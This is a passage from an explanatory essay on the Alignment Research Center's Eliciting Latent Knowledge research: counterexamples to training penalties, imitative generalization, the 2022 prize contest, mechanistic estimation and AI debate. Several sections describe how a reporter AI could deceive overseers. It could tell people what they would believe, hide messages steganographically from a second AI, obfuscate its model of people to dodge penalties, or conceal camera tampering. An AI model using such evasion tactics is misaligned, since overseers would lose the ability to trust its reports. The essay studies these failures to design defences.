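The stored description adds to the human simulator's length, so the complexity penalty might favor the direct translator. For the largest predictor in the table above, the direct translator needed 10.2 million bits. If that predictor takes 50 million bits to describe, the human simulator needs 51 million with the stored description, and the penalty favors the direct translator. But if the predictor takes only 100,000 bits, the human simulator needs 1.1 million, which is much shorter than the direct translator.

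A predictor can be very large and still have a short description. The same few physical laws govern every atom, and the Game of Life has three rules however large the grid is. But a real predictor's description would also have to include the starting conditions, such as the people in the room, and everything the predictor has learned about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues raise this difficulty. They doubt that it saves the repair, because the human simulator describes the human part of the predictor just as well as the direct translator does, but they don't consider the question completely settled. They also think the penalty is significantly promising when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is the typical case. Of the seven breaks, this one seems the least likely to describe a real system.

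### Inconsistent answers

The human simulator handles each case separately, so people might catch it by comparing its answers across cases. Suppose two runs of the vault involve almost the same actions, but the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious run, it is probably reporting what people would have concluded anyway.

A subtler check looks for odd correlations. Suppose the vault's plan repeatedly accesses one location in the camera's memory, which looks innocent but often corrupts the camera so that the diamond appears safe. The predictor gives tampering a 49 percent probability and the vault a 1 percent chance of stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People who don't know about the memory trick would give each event a 1 percent probability, and would expect the diamond to look safe only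 about 2 percent of the time.

The human simulator starts from the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time, then explains it as a person would. To a person, it seems equally likely that the vault stopped the thief or that somebody tampered with the camera, so the human simulator reports each in about 25 percent of runs and almost never reports both. If the two events were unrelated, they would occur together in about 6 percent of runs. The direct translator reports that the vault stopped the thief in 49 percent of runs, that somebody tampered with the camera in 1 percent, and both in about half a percent, as expected by chance. A penalty for reporting both less often than chance would predict therefore favours the direct translator.

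Christiano and colleagues find some support for this approach in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A questioner with little computing power can check many more claims by questioning two powerful witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one. Neither witness knows what the other has been asked, and preparing a false story that fits every possible pair of questions can be extremely hard. A reporter is in a similar position if it has no information about which other cases people will compare, so answering honestly might take less computation than keeping false answers consistent.

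The breaker needs a reporter that can remove the suspicious patterns from its answers with less computation than translating would take. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story will always pass the checks. If none did, the checks alone would determine the truth, but people usually also need a preference for simple explanations to choose between consistent stories.

The amount of computation required is harder to judge. To fake the right correlations, the reporter needs information about where people's expectations are wrong, and getting it might require running the predictor many times. A model of intermediate size could provide the same information with less computation. If the predictor's net were a trillion times the size of the human net and the intermediate model only twice its size, running the intermediate model many times would add very little computation. Christiano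 and colleagues call their overall argument "very far from watertight", and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give the direct translator a large advantage. However, because people's expectations contain real errors, a reporter that adjusted its answers to match them could look *more* consistent than an honest one.

The breaker's wins over the time and consistency penalties are therefore weak. The builder could not show in either round that training would find the direct translator, but the breaker could do little more than sketch how training might find something else. The breaker wins such rounds under the worst-case standard, but whether either penalty would work in practice is still an open question.

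### The conditions that the breaks exposed

Each counterexample describes a world in which a repair fails, and so identifies something the repair needs the world to be like.

| Repair | What it turned out to need |
|---|---|
| Labels from a human operator | People could have thought of any trick the AI uses |
| AI assistants | Explaining knowledge costs little more than acquiring it by gradient descent |
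| Penalty on complexity | The predictor is small enough that translation takes less description than a model of a person |
| Penalty on computation time | Some labelled cases are hard to infer from the video, but the predictor has solved them |
| Penalty on late-stage variables | The predictor settles what is true before it settles what people will believe |
| Penalty on working with many predictors | The predictor is long to describe, as well as large |
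| Penalty on inconsistency | A consistent false story costs more computation than translation |

None of these would have been on a list of the baseline strategy's assumptions. A careful engineer might have asked what the assistants would cost. But the order in which a predictor computes its variables matters only once somebody proposes to penalize a reporter for using the late ones, and it is hard to see how anyone would have listed that condition without first trying to build a reporter that avoids the penalty.

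The conditions also overlap, which affects any estimate of their combined probability. For example, a very large predictor causes problems for the penalties on complexity, time and inconsistency. Suppose each of the five penalties had a 30 percent chance of producing an honest reporter. The chance that at least one would work is about 83 percent if their chances are independent, but only 30 percent if all five fail in exactly the same circumstances.

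If ARC were given a powerful AI tomorrow, it would still use its broken repairs. It would train many reporters, with different penalties and different data, and treat an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that the failures it can describe may or may not come up in practice, and a method that fails in an imagined world may still detect tampering in the real one. As ARC explained to a reader, each added technique improves the odds that some reporter will notice a problem, and an extra reporter needs few resources compared with the predictor. This works only if the reporters haven't been trained to say alarming things or to disagree for its own sake. Even then, ARC thought the approach would almost certainly fail for large enough models that do their own optimisation.

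## Imitative generalization: when is a failure story plausible enough?

AI assistants could not fix the SmartVault strategy, because teaching people everything the predictor knows might take far more resources than training the predictor did. Christiano had already proposed a way to avoid this problem, which he called imitative generalization. Developers would search directly for the beliefs that would make people good at predicting the data, and people could then adopt those beliefs. His failure story for this method turned out to be impossible, but he kept a modified version of it, which shows how he decides whether a failure story is plausible.

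### Searching for beliefs

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, considers a forecaster who has more past data than anyone could read. The method has four steps:

1. People look at some candidate background material, *Z*, and judge how plausible it is. *Z* might contain a few models, some assumptions and a list of estimates.
2. People take *Z* on faith and use it to predict individual cases from the past data.
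3. Models learn to imitate these judgements, so that a computer can search through many candidates for the one with the highest score.
4. People use the winning *Z* to answer new questions, and another model learns to imitate their answers.

The score is

score(*Z*) = log P(*Z*) + sum of log P(*y* | *x*, *Z*)

where P(*Z*) is the plausibility people assign to *Z*, and P(*y* | *x*, *Z*) is the probability that somebody who believed *Z* would give to the right answer *y* in case *x*. The sum covers all the past cases.

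Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new photographs stand on grass. A neural network may learn that any picture with a lot of white in its bottom half shows a husky. The instruction "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the labelled photographs equally well, and people find it far more plausible. If they give it a probability of 1 in 100 and the rule about white pixels 1 in 100,000, the instruction scores about 6.9 higher (using natural logarithms), so the search chooses it.

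People extrapolate from the old questions to the new ones. The last step then trains a model on a random sample of the new questions, so the model never has to extrapolate from old to new itself. This training only ensures good answers on average, and Christiano agreed with a reader that a model could still give a catastrophic answer so rarely that it never came up in training.

It is harder to say what *Z* should look like. Barnes imagines a blind person labelling the photographs from written instructions, which would have to explain vision pixel by pixel. *Z* could instead be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, but then somebody has to judge whether the notes are right. Barnes calls the method a research proposal rather than an algorithm.

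A recent experiment gives some idea of how much performance is lost when what a model learns has to be readable. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Caleb Biddulph and colleagues improved a language model's written instructions instead of changing its internal numbers, so whatever it learned was stored as text. In two of their three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect better techniques to narrow the gap, and the experiment tested only part of imitative generalization, since no one judged plausibility. But a gap like this matters because, under ARC's rules, a method fails if it makes the system much less capable.

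### The world as atoms

Christiano and colleagues set these practical difficulties aside. In their version, *Z* is a change to the human Bayes net, and they search for the change that best lets people predict the vault's videos. The operator then uses the improved net to run the vault and label what happened. If everything goes well, people end up with the best net that the available computation can find, rather than just the best one they could have reached by doing science.

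Christiano described how imitative generalization could fail in *My research methodology*. Suppose the AI learns to model the world entirely as atoms. It predicts what people will do by simulating the atoms in their bodies, and it can easily read the video off the simulation, perhaps from the atoms of the computer that stores it. It has learned nothing else about how atoms relate to familiar objects. People who adopted this model could predict the video but would have no way to find the diamond among the atoms.

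The search has no reason to add the missing information, as some invented scores show:

| Candidate beliefs | Plausibility | Fit to the video | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms, and how to read off the video | −20 | −1,000 | −1,020 |
| The same, plus a correct account of which atoms form the diamond | −23 | −1,000 | −1,023 |
| The same, plus an incorrect account | −27 | −1,000 | −1,027 |

Each extra claim could be false, so adding it makes the whole set of claims less plausible. The video is already predictable without it, so the extra claim doesn't improve the prediction.

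One reader asked why people wouldn't notice that they could no longer predict what they cared about, and restart the search. They probably would notice, and developers could then require every candidate to include an account of diamonds. In the table, the correct account would beat the incorrect one. Christiano grants that there are many obvious fixes and says only that the story breaks the most obvious versions of the method. But requiring an account of diamonds works only if people find the correct account more plausible, and they may be unable to judge if the model uses concepts nobody has seen before. An account that picks out whatever would make people *believe* the diamond is there would also agree with everything they could check, so the human simulator problem would return.

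Christiano then found that his story was impossible. The simulated world contains the computer that runs the simulation. No computer can simulate all its own atoms, and everything else in the room, in full detail and still finish before the events it is forecasting.

Christiano called his relief "temporary". The AI would have to use shortcuts for some parts of the world, but not necessarily the ones humans use. It could use a model more detailed than people are used to or, more realistically, one that is simpler than an atom-level model but alien to people. The diamond would still be missing, and he concluded that something like this could probably happen.

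This seems a fair repair, because the failure never depended on the full detail, which was the impossible part of the story. It depended on the AI being able to predict the video without the concept of a diamond, and on that concept lowering the score. But the repaired story is also harder to refute, because there is much less to check in the claim that a model might be alien than in the claim about simulating every atom, which Christiano could check and which failed after "a little bit of inspection".

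### Ontology mismatch

The general problem is ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts an AI uses to model the world and those people use. Christiano and colleagues write that, in the worst case, the net that predicts best discards the familiar concepts. It could also keep their names but change their meanings, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

They describe several kinds of mismatch between how people and an AI think. People might think in terms of solid objects while the AI thinks in atoms. Or the AI might make long-range forecasts from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's way of thinking is neither more nor less detailed than ours and may contain nothing a person would recognise as a concept. They point out that researchers can recognise some of the computations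 inside large language models but not many others, though they think these models may mostly use human concepts that nobody has located yet.

The atoms version is the easiest mismatch to describe, but they consider it unlikely and think it would be comparatively easy to handle, since people could trace how the atoms make up the objects they know. They most fear a mismatch they can't describe in detail, which is awkward for a method that tests stories by adding detail.

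Being able to inspect the AI's net might help. Christiano and colleagues compare this to living in a simulation and being given its code by the aliens who run it. Working out the code from scratch might take us tens of thousands of years, but with the running code in front of us, we might recognise within a few years which parts correspond to ordinary life. This didn't satisfy them, because they wanted a procedure that would identify the right correspondence for any net, and they didn't have one.

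### A low bar

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who liked the method, asked Christiano how he could tell when a failure story was compelling enough that he should go back to looking for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that "a story is basically plausible until proven implausible," which he called a pretty low bar.

Around 2016, people had objected that iterated amplification, which builds a strong overseer out of many AI assistants, would struggle to translate between languages if the people involved knew only one of them. Shah saw Christiano's later reason for moving on as mostly a clearer and more general form of this objection, and asked what had changed. Christiano said he could probably always have told some story about how amplification might fail. Until mid-2017 he thought it might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental additions.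 He had also moved to more applied work in the meantime, which slowed his thinking about the theory.

So a plausible failure story showed that an algorithm was unfinished, but it was not enough to make him abandon it. He then had to judge whether to repair or replace the algorithm, and he saw no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new one.

Shah also worried that the standard for a plausible failure story might be so low that it rules out every proposal. He proposed a story that fits any training method and that nobody could prove implausible. In it, the designers fail to consider some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they did consider, and the rule fails when the overlooked circumstance arises.

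Christiano said that he starts from roughly this story, then asks which features of the rule and the circumstance lead to disaster. He tries to specify a model that does well in training but causes harm later. He then tries to defeat his own story by finding another model that does even better in training or is easier to learn. He considers a story plausible if there is a plausible way to fill in all its details. In practice he fills in only a limited number, because nobody can specify a billion parameters one at a time.

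Shah accepted this but doubted that he could apply the method himself, because so much depended on Christiano's intuition about when to stop. This is a weakness, because two careful researchers could disagree about whether a strategy has survived and have no agreed way to settle it. Christiano acknowledges a similar gap between his work and ordinary computer science. Computer science theorists also begin with a vague hard case, such as a network of two dense clusters joined by two links, but they can always write out the whole network if somebody objects. Alignment researchers can't do the same for a failure story, because they would have to write out the whole world.

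Requiring detail at least makes the stories useful. Shah's general story counts equally against every proposal, so it cannot help anyone choose between proposals or improve one. The atoms story, by contrast, describes a fault in the score that a builder can try to correct.

### Does simplicity make the test unfair?

Christiano agrees with the many people who object that no neural network will ever reason with a tidy Bayes net or simulate physics from the bottom up, and ARC doesn't expect people to reason with Bayes nets either. But he replies that capable models will probably do *some* things that resemble logical deduction or updating on evidence, and that a method which fails on simple thinking is unlikely to work on complicated thinking. In March 2021, he said he had not seen an alignment scheme that relied on complexity to work.

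Nine months later, ARC's own report contained something close to an exception. The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors fails if the predictor has a short description, but it might succeed if the description is long, though ARC doubts it. A predictor can have a long description and still reason in one tidy way, so this exception shows that extra length can help a method but gives little evidence about messiness.

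Christiano's better argument concerns how much of a model has to be well behaved. In a hypothetical model with 1,000 independent parts, if each part has a 1 percent chance of being easy to understand, at least one almost certainly is. If each instead has a 1 percent chance of being impossible to understand, the chance that all 1,000 are understandable is about 0.004 percent. Complexity therefore helps a method that needs to understand only one part, such as an alarm that any sign of tampering can set off, but hurts a method that needs to understand every part. ARC wants a reporter that never gives a plainly wrong answer when the model has the information to answer correctly, so the argument mostly holds for ARC's purposes.

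Messiness could also change the model size at which a method fails. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as a caricature, that a method that works on Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might work on a realistic AI with up to a trillion. They would still reject the method, but a developer whose largest model was well below a trillion parameters might reasonably use it.

Passing a simple test proves much less about a proposal than failing one does. Another reader of Christiano's post worried that solutions would work on toy cases but fail in practice. Christiano answered that an algorithm that handled every toy case would probably have the right basic shape, and that ARC planned to move on to messier cases afterwards.

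### What a rejected story leaves behind

A builder who rejects a story as unrealistic has to say what is unrealistic about it. When Christiano turns that reason into an explicit assumption, he also wants to know why the unrealistic detail justifies dismissing the failure. This matters in the atoms story, where the assumption "no computer can fully simulate a world that contains it" is safe but excludes only the first version of the story.

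Christiano's own example of a useful assumption is the strategy-stealing assumption. According to readers who quote *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), it holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy for gaining a similar amount of flexible influence. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy.

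The assumption rules out stories in which an AI serves its users faithfully but the users still lose out because unaligned rivals can gain power in ways the users cannot match. A builder who relies on it can concentrate on making the AI faithful and competitive.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that the assumption was more of a goal, since people would have to work to make it true. Christiano said he meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument, and agreed that the goal needed a better name. Dai also doubted that people could copy strategies too subtle for them to understand. Christiano conceded that the assumption could also fail if some people handed their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

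Once a builder has stated an assumption like this, others can challenge it directly, as Dai did. They can also see which failure stories would become plausible again if it were false. A simple list of assumptions, by contrast, need not link any of them to a particular failure.

Some assumptions would undermine the method, however. One reader, who thought alignment researchers were far too reluctant to make assumptions, asked whether Christiano would assume that a certain disastrous prediction error was possible but very unlikely. Under the worst-case standard, a builder can dismiss a story for contradicting a fact about the world, but not for being improbable. Accepting the reader's assumption would mean estimating how improbable the error is, as people do when they weight the entries in an inventory of assumptions.

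## The 2022 prize contest and the research that followed

ARC soon had to make estimates like this itself. In early 2022 it ran a contest in which anyone could take the builder's role and compete for prize money, and it had to decide how much could be assumed in a failure story used to deny an entrant the prize.

ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample it had published so far. A strategy could win without solving ELK, as long as it forced the breaker to add something new to the test case. The standard could rise during the contest, because ARC might post a popular idea with a counterexample, which later entries would also have to handle. ARC also paid four people a total of $11,000 for proposals they had made earlier, and added counterexamples for those proposals to its list.

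By 14 January, 25 people had sent in 30 proposals. *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports $70,000 in awards for them, including $20,000 for Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000, but he sat on ARC's board. Over the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, which ARC had reserved for an idea it had not considered before.

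Before the contest, ARC thought it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. Afterwards it reported that most entries tried approaches it had already considered, and that the entries converged more than it had expected. This is only weak evidence that few strategies exist, because the entrants had all read the same paper and were answering the same counterexamples.

### Nine things a builder could not assume

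ARC summarised its counterexamples as nine features of a world in which ELK looks especially hard. Each feature rules out an assumption the builder could otherwise make. An entry had to work in a world with all nine, or show that some of them were impossible or could not occur together.

| Feature of the hard test case | Assumption the builder loses |
|---|---|
| Translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can be extremely complex | An honest reporter has a short description |
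| The human net is far simpler than the predictor's | A model of a person is too complex to be worth learning |
| Each human concept depends on a large share of a huge predictor | An honest reporter can look up its answers quickly |
| Simulating a person well enough takes little computation | People can ask questions that a human simulator finds hard |
| The predictor can work out what people will believe before it works out what is true | The truth is available first |
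| The predictor is huge but has a short description | A bad reporter cannot cheaply store a description of the predictor |
| The predictor foresees tampering that looks normal to people | Tampering leaves some visible sign |
| Once the tampering has happened, no later action reveals it | Somebody can check afterwards |
| Hidden tampering has nothing recognisable in common with obvious tampering | Examples of obvious tampering help to catch the hidden kind |

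The right-hand column is an assumption inventory, although the breaker compiled it. An author normally lists the assumptions one proposal needs, but ARC listed assumptions that no proposal was allowed to make. ARC attached no probabilities because, under the worst-case standard, a feature only has to be possible to count against a proposal.

Putting all nine features into one world is a quick way to check a strategy for nine different dependencies. This may seem unfair, because all nine might rarely occur together. If each feature had an even chance of describing real AI systems, and the nine were independent, all nine would be present only one time in 512. But a strategy that relies on just one of the forbidden assumptions fails whenever that assumption is false, which in this example is half the time.

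ARC was less sure of some features than of others. It could not rule out that somebody would find a trick for generating questions that are hard for a human simulator, which would allow the builder to make that assumption again.

It also told entrants how the breaker would probably attack. The breaker would assume that the model chooses its answers to minimise whatever loss the developers had written down, so that you "get what you train for". Two of the main families of entries failed under this assumption.

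### Rewarding answers that help another AI

The human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen and the camera hacked. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, then describing that world. Its answers vary a lot, but people learn nothing more about the diamond from them.

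A better version rewards the reporter according to how well a second AI can use its answers for some task, most often guessing the numbers inside the predictor. If the second AI has limited computing power, true statements about the world would help it, but it may be unable to learn anything from answers that the reporter chose at random in this way.

ARC's first counterexample was steganography, hiding one message inside another. The reporter can choose between "the diamond is on the pedestal" and "on the pedestal is the diamond", and the choice passes one bit to the second AI without changing the sentence's meaning. When people are unsure of the answer to a question, the reporter can also use "yes" and "no" as an arbitrary code. Such a code can carry more information than honest answers. If the true answer is "yes" 99 percent of the time, an honest answer carries about 0.08 bits on average,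 while an arbitrary code can carry a full bit.

Entrants had ways to close these channels. Developers can strip out the phrasing or allow only a few possible answers, and they can require the answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter can't invent each one separately. The breaker then needs a reporter that hides its message in its choice of which consistent world to describe. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this in general with a reasonable amount of computation, but it could imagine cases where one could. For example, the reporter might encode its message in claims about the dark side of the moon, which hardly affect its other answers.

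Developers could avoid asking about the moon, but when tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant details open, including whether anybody tampered. A reporter that used its answer about tampering as part of its code would give false reports on the question that matters most.

### Penalising a hidden model of people

Other entrants tried to recognise the human simulator by the model of human reasoning it has to contain. Developers could train a second model to predict people's behaviour from the reporter's internal state, and penalise the reporter if the predictions are accurate. Or they could measure how much they have to alter the reporter before it predicts people well. An honest reporter also predicts people's answers to easy questions, so either test has to predict something else, such as how unsure a person will be.

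The breaker answers with a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. In cryptography, obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but its code is hard to use for anything else. ARC's extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, after which nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same length was scrambled. If the reporter is scrambled well enough, training a model of people from scratch is easier than extracting the one inside it, so the penalty never applies.

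Scrambling makes a program longer, but the breaker can choose a world in which the scrambled human simulator is still shorter than the direct translator. In the invented example used earlier for the complexity penalty, the direct translator for the largest predictor took 10.2 million bits and the human simulator took one million, so the human simulator could become ten times as long and still be shorter.

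Training may never find such a program, because gradient descent improves a model in small steps and is unlikely to arrive at strong cryptography. But ARC noted that much simpler scrambling would defeat each concrete proposal in this family, and the penalty rewards every small change that makes the model of people harder to find. The same trick defeated two attempts to fix the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors.

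### What the judges paid for

Both versions in the family that rewarded useful answers failed, but ARC paid at least $4,000 more for proposals whose failure required an extra assumption. It thought that a reporter could essentially always hide information in its phrasing, so proposals that failed for this reason received only an honourable mention. Hiding a message in the choice of a consistent world required what ARC called "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world", and proposals that forced the breaker to make this assumption won prizes.

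Sometimes the judges could not tell whether an assumption was new. Several entries penalised the reporter for reading too many of the predictor's variables, but let it choose which ones to read. They failed for almost the same reason as ARC's own penalty on late-stage variables, since a few variables may determine what people will believe without determining what is true. ARC said the counterexample was technically different but had an identical structure, and that it was unclear whether such an entry deserved a prize. Most of these entries also contained other ingredients, so the judges did not have to decide. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

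The judges ruled out every strategy under the worst-case standard, then ranked them by a less strict one. One contest entrant, reviewing the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) original paper, wanted it to go further and include estimates, such as that a proposal raised the chance of an honest reporter by 2 percent. The reviewer also asked what ARC would do if it expected human-level AI in two years and still had no worst-case solution.

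Ranking strategies by their failure stories cannot provide such an estimate, because a strategy whose only known failure is in a far-fetched world may also fail in an ordinary world that nobody has thought of. But the ranking does identify the strategies whose known failures are least likely, which would be useful to somebody who had to choose one quickly.

### The forecasts and the record

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand much better why it is difficult. Christiano was more cautious in his own estimates, giving a 50 percent chance of a worst-case solution and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

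After the contest, his co-author Mark Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick without revealing anything like a core obstruction. He gave a complete worst-case solution perhaps a one-in-three chance, and said ARC would probably keep to the full problem until it found a counterexample showing a fundamental reason why no solution was possible. One commenter thought this was a mistake because it excluded the most promising directions. The commenter argued that training data never fully determines a model, so a solution has to rely on some structure that real models have, which is impossible if it must work for every conceivable model.

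*How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, an ARC researcher's account of the method, describes most of the proposals in the 2021 paper as "potshots", or direct attempts to solve the whole problem in case it turned out to be easy. ARC thought they had a non-trivial chance of working, but none did.

The next step was to study cases small enough to write out in full. In one of them, two cameras each show a diamond if the diamond is there or if somebody has hacked that camera. If a single hack controls both cameras, the formulas become

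camera 1 = diamond OR hack

camera 2 = diamond OR hack

Swapping the words "diamond" and "hack" doesn't change these formulas, so no method could tell from them which is which. A researcher then has to ask what real situations contain that the formulas leave out.

By the end of 2022, ARC had neither a solution nor a proof that none exists. This is consistent with a 25 percent forecast, which implied that major progress would probably not come in time. The joint forecast looks worse. ARC understood much better why particular strategies fail, but Xu's comment suggests that it had not found a single underlying reason. It is still unknown whether a worst-case solution exists.

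### From translation to explanation

In ARC's next plan, which it calls mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers would look for an explanation of the predictor's behaviour in ordinary cases, then check whether the same explanation covers a new case. This did not require a reporter that could translate the predictor's concepts. Suppose the predictor usually forecasts a diamond on camera because a diamond is in front of the lens. If it forecasts the same picture because a thief will put up a screen, the usual explanation does not apply, and an alarm can go off even if nobody understands the trick.

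The explanations would be heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument resembles a proof but supports only a best guess, which further arguments can overturn. For example, the argument may treat two quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection between them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* in effect lists the plan's assumptions by dividing it into three challenges: defining heuristic arguments formally, finding explanations of a model's behavior that are specific enough, and checking whether a particular case happens "because of" a given explanation. Its author expected significant progress within six months, but had no simple reason to think that anyone could find the explanations efficiently, and called this the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

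Critics criticised the same entry. David Matolcsi worked at ARC for a little over a year and explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why the experience left him sceptical. An explanation of a large model has a limited budget, so there must be a way to decide which parts of the model's behaviour to explain in the most detail. In the first of his three posts, Matolcsi argues that explaining anything interesting depends on solving this problem, that the problem seems extremely hard, and that nobody knows how to solve it. Hilton (2025), of ARC, recommended the posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to anyone who wanted to understand the objections to ARC's plans.

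### Competing with sampling

During 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its work around a more measurable goal, which *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. ARC wants to get an estimate at least as good from the network's structure.

Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three independent conditions are all true, and each is true for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, and random sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to measure it. Somebody who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate the probability of each with about a million runs and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

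The principle says that for any network design there is an estimator which, given a network of that design and a short explanation of its structure, satisfies

average squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. These are the error and the cost of random sampling. With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error may be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance.

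ARC's first version had a loophole: the "explanation" could state the right answer and the estimator could copy it. The corrected version makes the estimator answer a randomly chosen question about the network, so memorising a single answer doesn't help.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it must not rely on the assumption that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling suggests that it nearly always outputs 1, but a mechanistic estimator counts only those hundred cases until there is a structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs. ARC requires this because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anybody samples.

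The principle is hard to attack with counterexamples. If an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC says the explanation must have left out some structure, so a defender can always hope for a better explanation. A breaker would have to show that no short explanation works, which is much harder than finding a counterexample to one penalty.

ARC's evidence so far comes mainly from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, simple networks of fully connected layers. Its algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out summary statistics layer by layer, without running the network. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation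 for wide random MLPs*, compares this result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step, which has to follow a network through training, should be much harder. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, extended the approach to problems such as counting the solutions of random logic formulas, which also involve no learning.

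The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now has a second contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* asks for better estimation algorithms for the same kind of random network. A computer can measure an algorithm's error, so the judges don't have to decide whether a counterexample makes a substantive extra assumption. But the new question is much less closely related to whether the diamond is safe.

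### Obfuscation again

The scrambled programs from the 2022 contest still influence the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), an ARC researcher warns that if somebody could obfuscate a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore intends to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it forms. The record would help an estimator calculate the probability of a catastrophe, and developers would train the network to lower that estimate.

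ARC has also relaxed its limit on computation. In 2021, a strategy could use only a little more than ordinary training. *Competing with sampling* allows the search for an explanation to take as long as the training, and calls a doubling of computation "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". This is a sensible concession, but a developer in a close race might not accept the doubling, which was the original reason for the limit.

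Mechanistic anomaly detection, meant to tell a real diamond from a faked picture, is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". According to the overview, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the overview's author could not begin to say how it would work. It depends on the last of the three challenges from 2022, one of the two on which ARC had expected significant progress within six months. The overview also states that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into useful advice for an estimator.

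### A counterexample to ARC's own conjecture

ARC had hoped to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with something formal. It conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does better than sampling by at least a small margin. The squared error of sampling shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* after *N* runs, so its sum over all *N* grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. The conjecture required an estimator for which this sum is finite. If one always existed, AI systems could search for estimators with this property, and nobody would have to judge whether they were mechanistic.

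On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. They checked it in the proof-checking language Lean and concluded that it was a fundamental obstacle rather than a loophole in the wording. Strictly, the counterexample disproves a closely related conjecture about how many queries an estimator must make. Extending the result to computing time may require a further assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

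The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and ARC became only slightly less confident in it. That seems reasonable, since the counterexample concerns the extra margin and not the ability to keep up with sampling. But the principle is also harder to refute because it is less precise. People would still argue about what counts as mechanistic if someone proposed a counterexample to it, whereas a computer could check the counterexample to the conjecture.

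The work had taken about six months and roughly one person-year. ARC called this a strategic mistake even given what it knew at the time, because it should have expected AI systems to be able to settle such a formal problem soon. It has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for systems that are even better at technical problems.

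## AI debate: a counterexample answered with an explicit assumption

The builders in ARC's contest tried to make a single reporter honest. AI debate, an older proposal, sets two AIs against each other and rewards each for exposing the other's lies. It also faced a serious counterexample, but in this case its builders found an answer that depends on an assumption they could state exactly.

### Two debaters and a judge

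*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that both debaters thought strongest, not every argument about Alaska and Bali.

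The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, they hope that both debaters will be honest at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Training also has to find such an equilibrium, and the resulting debaters should be about as capable as AIs trained without safety measures. The judges have to be good enough too, which is doubtful because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.

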